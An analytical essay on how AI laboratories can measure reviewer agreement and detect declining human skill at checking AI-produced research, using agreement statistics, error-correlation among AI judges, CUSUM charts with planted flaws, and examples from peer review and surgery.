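*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. To establish the correct answers, Baig and colleagues had to find out how far human researchers agree. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model had written three proposals in response to each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised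 their scores.

The table shows how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Judgments compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 46% | 83% |

The headline rise from 53 to 68 percent therefore comes from combining discussion with a filter for confidence. Discussion without the filter didn't raise agreement. It may still help people who end up sure, since averaging the partners' original scores instead of letting them talk gave only 57 percent. But the 68 percent comes from 58 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 55 to 79 percent, and the 83 percent comes from only 18 comparisons.

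Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, after discussion and with strong confidence. Including pairs written for different questions gave 166 pairs, and limiting how often any proposal could appear reduced them to 92. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so for each proposal the team drew a score at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. They then checked whether the same proposal scored higher. It did in 77 percent of the 85 pairs without a tie. Dropping a different selection of pairs would have given between 70 and 82 percent. A more common measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

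Agreement is higher on the 92 pairs because the filters remove close calls, not because the researchers judged any better. If one researcher is sure that a proposal is two points better on a five-point scale, others are more likely to see the difference too. Baig and colleagues also justified the filters by showing that they raised agreement in the same data, which probably inflates the result a little. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that person.

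Scores on the unfiltered proposals can barely fall, since 53 percent is already close to chance. Scores on the filtered pairs could fall by 27 points, but they would show only whether a reviewer can still recognise the clear cases.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has measured disagreement on a larger scale. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the conference, had two separate committees review a tenth of the submissions. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The 2021 committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

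| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after the first reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |

In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 disagreement rate counts the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, although neither committee reached a decision on them. Excluding them, the rate was 26.6 percent, almost the same as in 2014, even though the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold.

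Much of this disagreement is a matter of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general harshness, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. After they removed the harshness, the shared part and the remainder were about equal. A laboratory whose reviewers disagree about a quarter of proposals therefore has no particular reason to worry, though a rise from a quarter to a third would deserve more attention.

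### Agreement beyond chance

Two committees that each reject three quarters of papers will often agree even if they draw lots. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In 2014, the committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, so the observed agreement, A, is 0.741. One committee accepted 25.9 percent of the papers and the other accepted 26.5 percent. If their decisions were independent, both would accept a paper with probability 0.259 × 0.265 and both would reject it with probability 0.741 × 0.735, so the agreement expected by chance, C, is about 0.613. Kappa is then 0.128 / 0.387, or 0.33. For 2021, kappa is 0.34, or 0.31 without the withdrawn papers.

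*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) points out several faults in kappa. It counts two people making the same mistake as agreement, and it tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers independently reach the right verdict on 90 percent of flawed reports and 90 percent of sound ones. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the reports are flawed, but only 0.25 if one in twenty is. If a laboratory's AI system started making fewer mistakes, its reviewers' kappa would therefore fall even though their skill hadn't changed.

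### What a change in agreement can reveal

Suppose two reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts on questions that have right answers, although nobody knows them. The first is right with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

| First reviewer right | Second reviewer right | Calculation | Agreement |
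|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.64 + 0.04 | 68% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.48 + 0.08 | 56% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.36 + 0.16 | 52% |
| Copies an AI system | Copies the same AI system | Always the same verdict | 100% |

If one reviewer loses skill, agreement drops by 12 points, which an employer could notice. If both lose skill, it drops by 16 points, so a shared loss is still visible as long as the reviewers' errors stay independent. But if both copy the same AI system, they always agree, however often it is wrong.

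Disagreement can reveal one reviewer's decline, but it can miss a decline that all reviewers share if they rely on the same AI system, even for only some cases. Suppose two reviewers who were each right 80 percent of the time are now right only 60 percent of the time, and both accept the AI system's verdict on the same third of the cases. They agree on all of that third and on 52 percent of the rest, so they agree on 68 percent overall, the same as before their decline.

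### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When two reviewers start to disagree more, their agreement rate can't show which of them has got worse. A third reviewer makes this possible. The formula for agreement can also take this form:

2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three reviewers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose the first reviewer agrees with each of the others 56 percent of the time, and the others agree with each other 68 percent of the time. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.36. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.04, where p₁ is the first reviewer's accuracy, so p₁ is 60 percent. The same steps give 80 percent for each of the others. The calculation needs no answer key, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the reviewers do better than guessing.

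Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for medical records, where the true answer was often unavailable. It allows each judge to have a separate hit rate and false-alarm rate. A computer can start by treating the majority's verdict on each item as correct, and use those verdicts to estimate each judge's two rates and the share of items that are flawed. From these estimates, it recalculates the probability that each item is flawed, giving more weight to the better judges. It repeats the estimation and recalculation until the numbers barely change.

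The result can differ from the majority's judgment. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that applies equally well to reviewers. Suppose one report in five is flawed and three reviewers have judged the same report.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 75% | 40% | Flawed |
| Second reviewer | 65% | 30% | Flawed |
| Third reviewer | 90% | 20% | Sound |

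The probability that a report is flawed and gets these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. The probability that it is sound and gets them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. So the chance that this report is flawed is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), about 11 percent, even though two of the three reviewers flagged it.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews such methods and shows why they need at least three judges. Each of the three judges has two unknown error rates, and the share of flawed items is a seventh unknown. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and counting the items in each combination gives seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. Two judges give only three independent numbers for five unknowns, which is too few.

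Walter and Irwig applied the method to three radiologists who each read chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The second radiologist appeared to miss 36 percent of cases, against about 24 percent for the first and 25 percent for the third, and to raise about three times as many false alarms. But Walter and Irwig note that the second could also look worse because the first and third made the same mistakes. With three judges, the estimates use up all the data, leaving none to test whether the judges' errors are independent. Four or more judges allow such a test, though it may miss moderate dependence.

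The method also assumes that each judge's behaviour is constant, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, so a laboratory tracking skill should fit it separately to each year's verdicts instead of pooling them. Another assumption is that every item has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the method on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where people can reasonably differ, and found that it treated legitimate minority views as incompetence. The method therefore suits verdicts on whether a result is correct better than verdicts on which proposal deserves funding.

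### Who counts as independent

Comparing a reviewer with an expert is useful only if they make different mistakes. Walter and Irwig expected clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients, and researchers who learned the field from the same papers and tools probably share mistakes too. As Cortes and Lawrence put it, "Consistency does not imply correctness". Committees that chose papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent, and if a whole field stopped checking for leaked test data, its members could go on agreeing with each other about every report.

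Researchers who still run experiments themselves are the obvious comparison, since they have kept up the practice that the reviewers have lost. They are becoming scarce, so a company like Anthropic might have to pay some people to work without AI. These researchers should give their verdicts unaided, before they hear anyone else's.

Outside experts are less likely to share one laboratory's habits, but they may well use the same AI models. They would also need a briefing on the project, and laboratory staff who give it can pass on their own opinions. It is safer to give the experts the raw material and let them ask questions.

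Living experts may lose their skill too, so a laboratory can compare its reviewers' judgments with a sealed archive. It asks a panel to judge a set of proposals, records the verdicts and reasons, and hides them. Three years later, its reviewers judge the same proposals unaided. Archived proposals can leak or go out of date, and some will look foolish because someone has since tried them and they failed. If hands-on researchers now disagree with the archived verdicts as much as the reviewers do, opinion in the field has probably changed.

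Part of such an archive already exists for conference papers. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. It published both sets of reviews for the accepted papers and for rejected papers whose authors agreed. An examiner could ask reviewers to judge those papers today and check whether they disagree with the two committees more than the committees disagreed with each other. However, reviewers may remember the better-known papers, and accepted papers are overrepresented.

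AI reviewers are a weak source of second opinions, because the best AI model scored only 60 percent on the TASTE pairs in August 2026 and different models tend to make the same mistakes. Laboratories will still be tempted to rely on them because they are the cheapest option. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe AI agents that did research for several weeks and had a fresh agent review each result. They estimate that a full review by people would take months.

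If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries roughly as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models pick the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

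Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with older models that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Ten judges built from five smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

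When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. On the same kinds of task, the effective number of independent human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy that the models lost through shared errors. Neither experiment involved reviewing research, where errors could be more or less correlated.

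A laboratory could calculate the same number for its human reviewers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of items with trusted answers to find the mistakes that AI judges share, and planted flaws could reveal the mistakes that human reviewers share. If the average correlation among ten reviewers' errors rose from 0.1 to 0.5 on equally difficult items, the group's value would fall from about five independent reviewers to fewer than two. This would suggest that they all relied on AI or had acquired the same blind spot, even if they agreed more than ever.

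### When the dissenter is right

A reviewer who disagrees with the panel may have seen something the others missed. After the 2021 experiment, the NeurIPS organisers showed the senior reviewers in charge of disputed papers what the other committee had written, and asked for their opinion. In 48 percent of the answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline, in 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they conceded that the other committee had been right. In some disputes, one committee had found a specific problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered them fatally flawed.

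Shared reliance on AI makes this objection much stronger. Suppose one reviewer works unaided and is right 80 percent of the time, while two colleagues copy an AI system that is right 70 percent of the time. The two colleagues always agree with each other. The independent reviewer agrees with them in 62 percent of cases (56 percent where all three are right and 6 percent where all three are wrong). From these agreement rates, the calculation for three reviewers gives an estimated accuracy of 100 percent for the two copyists and only 62 percent for the independent reviewer, who is actually the most accurate of the three.

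So a reviewer's growing disagreement with a panel should prompt a closer look rather than a conclusion about the reviewer's skill. Examining the reasons for the disagreements can help. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
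| Different weight on importance, novelty or feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 18–19% |

If a reviewer increasingly misreads proposals or overlooks well-known work, something is wrong, but the cause could be haste rather than lost skill. If they increasingly disagree with independent experts about what matters, they may have changed their mind for good reasons. When a dispute depends on a fact, such as whether a proof holds, someone outside the panel can check the fact without being told who took which side.

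The laboratory should also record each person's verdict before the discussion, because partners' verdicts are no longer independent once they have talked. It should not reward agreement with the panel, because reviewers who expect to lose standing for dissenting can protect themselves by predicting what their colleagues will say. If everyone uses the same AI system, reviewers can easily do this by asking it.

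## How soon a decline can be detected

Scores on all of these tests vary by chance. A reviewer who catches 80 of 100 planted flaws one year might catch 74 the next with no change in skill. A laboratory therefore needs many answers to tell a decline from bad luck, and the reviewer continues to approve work while the laboratory collects them.

### How precisely one test measures skill

The standard error of d′, which is the typical gap between the measured score and the true one, is approximately

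standard error = √[ H(1 − H) / (n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (m × φ(z(F))²) ]

H is the hit rate on n flawed items, F is the false-alarm rate on m sound ones, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. Gan and Gan apply this approximation to a team that catches 50 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which is a d′ of 1.65. With 100 flawed and 100 sound items, the standard error is about 0.25. Most of this error comes from the sound items, because they produce only about five false alarms. With 400 sound items, the standard error drops to 0.16.

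A test with 100 flawed items and 100 sound ones can reveal a large shortfall. To catch 90 percent of errors at the same false-alarm rate, the team would need a d′ of 2.93, about five standard errors above its current d′. But the test is too small to detect the loss from one period without practice. In Gan and Gan's illustration, that loss would lower d′ from 1.65 to about 1.53, while the difference between two such tests has a standard error of 0.35. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss, each test would need roughly 7,000 flawed items and 7,000 sound ones.

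The reviewer whose hit rate falls from 80 to 60 percent, while false alarms stay at 10 percent, is an intermediate case. Their d′ drops by 0.59, and the difference between two tests has a standard error of 0.31. A laboratory that compares this reviewer's results from one annual test to the next would find a statistically significant drop only about half the time.

### What pooling gains and hides

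Averaging the scores of ten reviewers who each take the test on different items cuts the standard error to about a third of one person's. If they all take the same items, an unusually hard set lowers every score, and averaging doesn't correct for that. If all ten reviewers lose 0.59, the average falls by six times its standard error, but if only one does, it falls by 0.06, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

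Surgery has the same problem. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, examined the death rates that the UK publishes for individual surgeons. The median bowel-cancer surgeon had done 55 operations in three years. With that many operations, there is only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a surgeon whose death rate is three times the national median of 3 percent. A 90 percent chance would require more than 200 operations. For thyroid surgery, where deaths are much rarer, a whole career would probably be too short to detect even a death rate five times as high as usual.

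Harrison and colleagues recommend analysing rare outcomes mainly by hospital, although a poor surgeon can then go unnoticed if good colleagues compensate. They also recommend measuring things that happen often. A laboratory can do this by planting flaws for reviewers to find, because the examiner decides how many there are.

### A running total of misses

If reviewers are tested once a year, a decline that starts the week after one test goes undetected until the next. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this delay by updating after every result. The statistician E. S. Page developed it for factories in 1954. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted it for surgeons whose patients differ in risk.

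The chart keeps a total X that starts at zero. After each planted flaw, the examiner adds a score W and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

new X = max(0, old X + W)

W is the natural logarithm of the result's probability after the decline divided by its probability before the decline. Suppose the laboratory wants to detect a fall in the hit rate from 80 to 60 percent. A miss becomes twice as probable, so it adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the total. A catch becomes three-quarters as probable, so it subtracts ln(4/3), or 0.29. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit, here 3. At that point, the results since the total was last at zero are at least 20 times as probable with a hit rate of 60 percent as with one of 80 percent.

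A reviewer who misses six of eight planted flaws could set off the alarm like this:

| Planted flaw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss | Miss |
| Total | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 2.48 | 2.20 | 2.89 | 3.58 |

Resetting the total to zero stops good results from building up as credit that would delay a later alarm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgeons with a normal death rate of 10 percent who had 93 ordinary operations and then six deaths in a row. Immediately after those deaths, the CUSUM was over its limit in every run, while a popular chart that lets credit build up was over its limit in only 32 percent of runs.

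After the reviewer's hit rate falls to 60 percent, the total rises by an average of 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.105, per planted flaw. Dividing the limit by this average rise gives a simple estimate of the delay, based on the theory in Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*. Here that is 3 / 0.105, or about 29 planted flaws. At ten a month, the alarm comes after about three months. If the reviewer also sees five real flaws a month, they will miss about six of the 15 that arrive in that time, about three more than before the decline.

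The estimate is slightly pessimistic, because early catches can't push the total below zero. Steiner and colleagues describe a more exact method, which gives an average delay of 23 planted flaws. But the delay varies a lot from one decline to the next, so three months is a sensible figure for planning.

### False alarms and the rate of testing

A run of bad luck will eventually set off the alarm even for a reviewer whose skill hasn't changed. With the limit at 3, this happens on average once every 275 planted flaws, or a little over two years at ten flaws a month. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer, but it also means a real decline takes longer to detect.

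| Alarm limit | Average planted flaws until the alarm, after the fall to 60% | Average planted flaws between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | about 80 |
| 3 | 23 | about 275 |
| 4 | 33 | about 820 |

Raising the limit by one point delays detection by another nine or ten flaws but roughly triples the time between false alarms. This is worthwhile for a large team, because false alarms add up across its reviewers. The next table keeps the limit at 3 and assumes each reviewer sees five real flaws a month.

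| Planted flaws per reviewer per month | Months until the alarm | Extra real flaws missed by then | False alarms per year among 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2 | 9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1 | 17 |

If each reviewer gets ten planted flaws a month, raising the limit to 4 would cut the team's false alarms from nine a year to three and delay a real alarm by a month. But a laboratory may not be able to manage ten a month. Twenty reviewers would need 200 altered pieces of research a month, or fewer if several people review the same one. Each reviewer would also see three times as many flaws as in ordinary work, which may make them more alert.

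A single chart for the whole team needs far fewer planted flaws per person to detect a decline they all share. If each of the 20 reviewers gets one planted flaw a month and all of them decline together, the shared chart detects it after 23 flaws, or about five weeks, whereas separate charts would take nearly two years. If only half of them decline, the shared chart needs more than 50 flaws. If only one declines, the team's hit rate falls from 80 to 79 percent, and an alarm is hardly more likely than if nobody had declined. A laboratory that worries about both shared and individual declines therefore needs both kinds of chart.

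### Difficulty, and smaller losses

Planted flaws differ in difficulty, just as surgical patients differ in risk. Steiner and colleagues used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. An unadjusted chart showed the trainee surgeons doing remarkably well and an experienced surgeon doing badly. Both differences disappeared after adjustment for the patients' risk, because the trainees had been given the easier cases.

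The same adjustment works for reviewers if the examiner knows how often competent people miss each item. With the chart's assumption that a decline multiplies the odds of a miss by the same factor for every flaw, the scores are:

| Share of competent reviewers who miss the flaw | Score for a miss | Score for a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.90 | −0.08 |
| 20% | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| 50% | +0.37 | −0.61 |

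Missing an easy flaw is stronger evidence of decline than missing a hard one. If the examiner starts planting harder flaws without adjusting the scores for difficulty, the chart will signal a decline even when the reviewers' skill hasn't changed.

The chart counts only misses, so the laboratory also needs the reviewer's verdicts on sound work to tell lost skill from a higher threshold.

Smaller losses of skill take longer to detect but let fewer errors through each month. Suppose the laboratory designs a separate chart for each size of loss and sets each chart's limit to give one false alarm per 275 planted flaws.

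| Hit rate falls from 80% to | Average planted flaws until the alarm | Months at ten a month | Extra real flaws missed, at five a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 70% | about 51 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 75% | about 96 | 9.6 | 2.4 |

The number of extra errors is almost the same in all three cases. Nobody knows in advance how large a drop will be, but a laboratory can run several charts at once, which Wang and Xie list as one way to handle an unknown change. Each extra chart adds some false alarms.

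A gradual decline is harder to detect with a chart designed for a sudden one. In the chart for a fall to 60 percent, the total tends to go down while the hit rate is above about 71 percent. A reviewer who loses one percentage point a month takes nine months to fall to that rate, and an alarm before then depends partly on chance.

### From the alarm to a remedy

Responding to a warning sign can take months. Since 2007, a system at Imperial College London has used CUSUM charts to look for unusually high death rates in English hospitals across 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, found that a median of 15 weeks passed between a chart crossing its limit and the letter alerting the hospital. Cases that the national regulator investigated stayed open for a median of 23 weeks after the letter. Hospitals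 found care they could improve in 69 percent of the alerts the regulator pursued.

That is about nine months from alarm to closed case. If an AI laboratory took as long, the reviewer in the main example would let through nine extra errors after the alarm, in addition to the three before it. A laboratory scores its own planted flaws, so it should be able to start responding within days. Speeding up the response could prevent more errors than speeding up the alarm.

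Some of the hospital alerts were probably due to chance. Each chart had only a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per year, but the system monitored about 135 hospital organisations for 122 conditions each. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* that this could produce up to 49 false alarms in three years, or 19 percent of the 255 alerts in their study.

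They also found that the death rate, relative to what they expected for the patients, fell by 61 percent in the nine months after an alert. The alerts may not have caused this fall, because a chart issues an alert when results are at their worst, and results that are bad partly through luck tend to improve by themselves. A reviewer's score will also tend to rise after an alert, even if the retraining was useless. To judge the retraining fairly, a laboratory could randomly choose which of the flagged reviewers to retrain first, while second readers cover for all of them.

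An alarm can also have causes other than a loss of skill. Steiner and colleagues want an independent expert to examine the cases that triggered it, since another member of the team may be at fault or the model may have left out a risk. In a laboratory, the examiner may have introduced a new kind of flaw, or the reviewer may have had a bad month.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining takes time too, and skill may keep fading until it takes effect. Gan and Gan describe this with a survival rate, q, which is the share of a person's capability that remains after one period without practice or training. They measure capability as d′² minus the d′² of people with no special training. If newly started training first counts after L periods, the capability needed at the start is

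starting capability = required capability / q^(L − 1)

This formula gives the reserve of 1.37 in the earlier example, where people lose 10 percent of their capability per period and training takes four periods to take effect. Someone who starts with exactly the required capability falls to 73 percent of it before the training takes effect. The reserve depends heavily on the rate of loss and the training delay, both of which are hypothetical here.

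| Capability lost per period | Reserve if training counts after 4 periods | After 8 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.17 times the requirement | 1.43 times |
| 10% | 1.37 times | 2.09 times |
| 20% | 1.95 times | 4.77 times |

Suppose a laboratory needs a hit rate of at least 80 percent at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Using Gan and Gan's figure of 0.25 for the d′² of untrained people, a reserve of 1.37 times the requirement means starting at a hit rate of about 88 percent. If the laboratory also needs two periods to notice a problem, help arrives after six periods instead of four, and the reserve has to be 1/0.9⁵, or 1.69, times the requirement. The laboratory needs less reserve if training is already under way or if people get practice from checking work by hand in the meantime.

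Gan and Gan would estimate the survival rate by testing people repeatedly and working out how strongly each score depends on the previous one, after allowing for practice and training. Luck in the scores weakens that relationship, so skill seems to fade faster than it does. If half the variation between people's scores were luck, a survival rate of 90 percent would look like 45 percent. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test into two halves whose errors are independent.

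### Better checkers and weaker reserves

The skill people have in reserve when they need it depends on how much practice their employer has paid for. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation buys less practice when its automated checker is better. The full results also cover a checker of intermediate quality and show how each organisation rebuilds its skill after the checker fails.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
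|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model, not from observations, and they assume a loss of 15 percent of capability per period and a checker that is unavailable a fifth of the time. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, but even the direction can change if the checker makes human expertise more useful instead of replacing it.

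The organisation with the best checker isn't being careless, because over the long run it misses fewer errors than the one with the worst checker (8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent). But during interruptions it misses more (41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent). An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from its mistakes keeps even less skill, so with the intermediate checker it catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

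If the checker fails suddenly, the laboratory won't have time to plant 30 flaws and wait for the chart to signal an alarm. It must therefore test reviewers without the checker and chart their results while the checker still works, even though its finished research may be steadily improving and nobody sees a reason to test them.

An organisation can also set a minimum level of skill. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker could guarantee catching at least half of all errors at any time for about 15 percent more than its lowest possible cost. American nuclear plants require a minimum amount of practice. To stay active, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter, and one who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Gan and Gan suggest a similar rule for checking work, which would require people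 to catch a minimum share of errors rather than work a minimum number of hours.

### While the alarm is under investigation

A larger test is the quickest way to find out whether an alarm is real. Suppose the laboratory gives the reviewer 30 new planted flaws in a week and treats ten or more misses as confirmation. A reviewer whose hit rate has fallen to 60 percent has an 82 percent chance of missing at least ten, compared with 6 percent for a reviewer still at 80 percent.

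Until the result is known, the laboratory can add a second reader, ask the reviewer to object more readily, or hold the work back. Suppose the reviewer gets 100 pieces of research a month, five of them flawed, and the share of flawed pieces they catch has fallen to 60 percent.

| Interim response | Flawed pieces approved per month | Sound pieces flagged or held per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 9.5 |
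| Reviewer lowers their threshold | 1.0 | 23 |
| Second reader with an 80% hit rate, either can object | 0.4 | 18 |
| Hold everything | 0 | 95 |

Lowering the threshold brings the hit rate back to 80 percent, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 24 percent, and somebody has to recheck the sound work that the reviewer flags. This trade gets worse as skill falls. In Gan and Gan's simulation, accepting false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent raises detection without the checker from 50.0 to 78.9 percent in the intermediate organisation. In the organisation with the best checker, the same change raises it to only 50.6 percent.

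A second reader does better in both respects in this example, but this means reading nearly 90 more pieces a month. The table assumes that the two readers' errors are independent. If the second reader catches only 60 percent of the flaws the first missed, 0.8 flawed pieces get through instead of 0.4. A second reader who relies on the same AI checker may add very little. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against letting people oversee work if they benefit from its approval, which would rule out members of the team that produced it.

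Holding work back is the only response that doesn't depend on anybody's skill. It makes sense for the release of a new model or the result of a safety test, where a few weeks' delay does less harm than a serious mistake. Applied to every code change, it would stop a laboratory's work, and managers would soon abandon it after several false alarms.

Telling the reviewer to be more careful takes less effort than any of these, but the effect may not last. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that extra vigilance can fade after a single correct task. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, and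 seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct this.

If the larger test confirms the decline, the reviewer has already approved some flawed work. The decline began roughly when the chart's total was last at zero. A second reader can start with what the reviewer has approved since then, first checking the results that other people are already building on.
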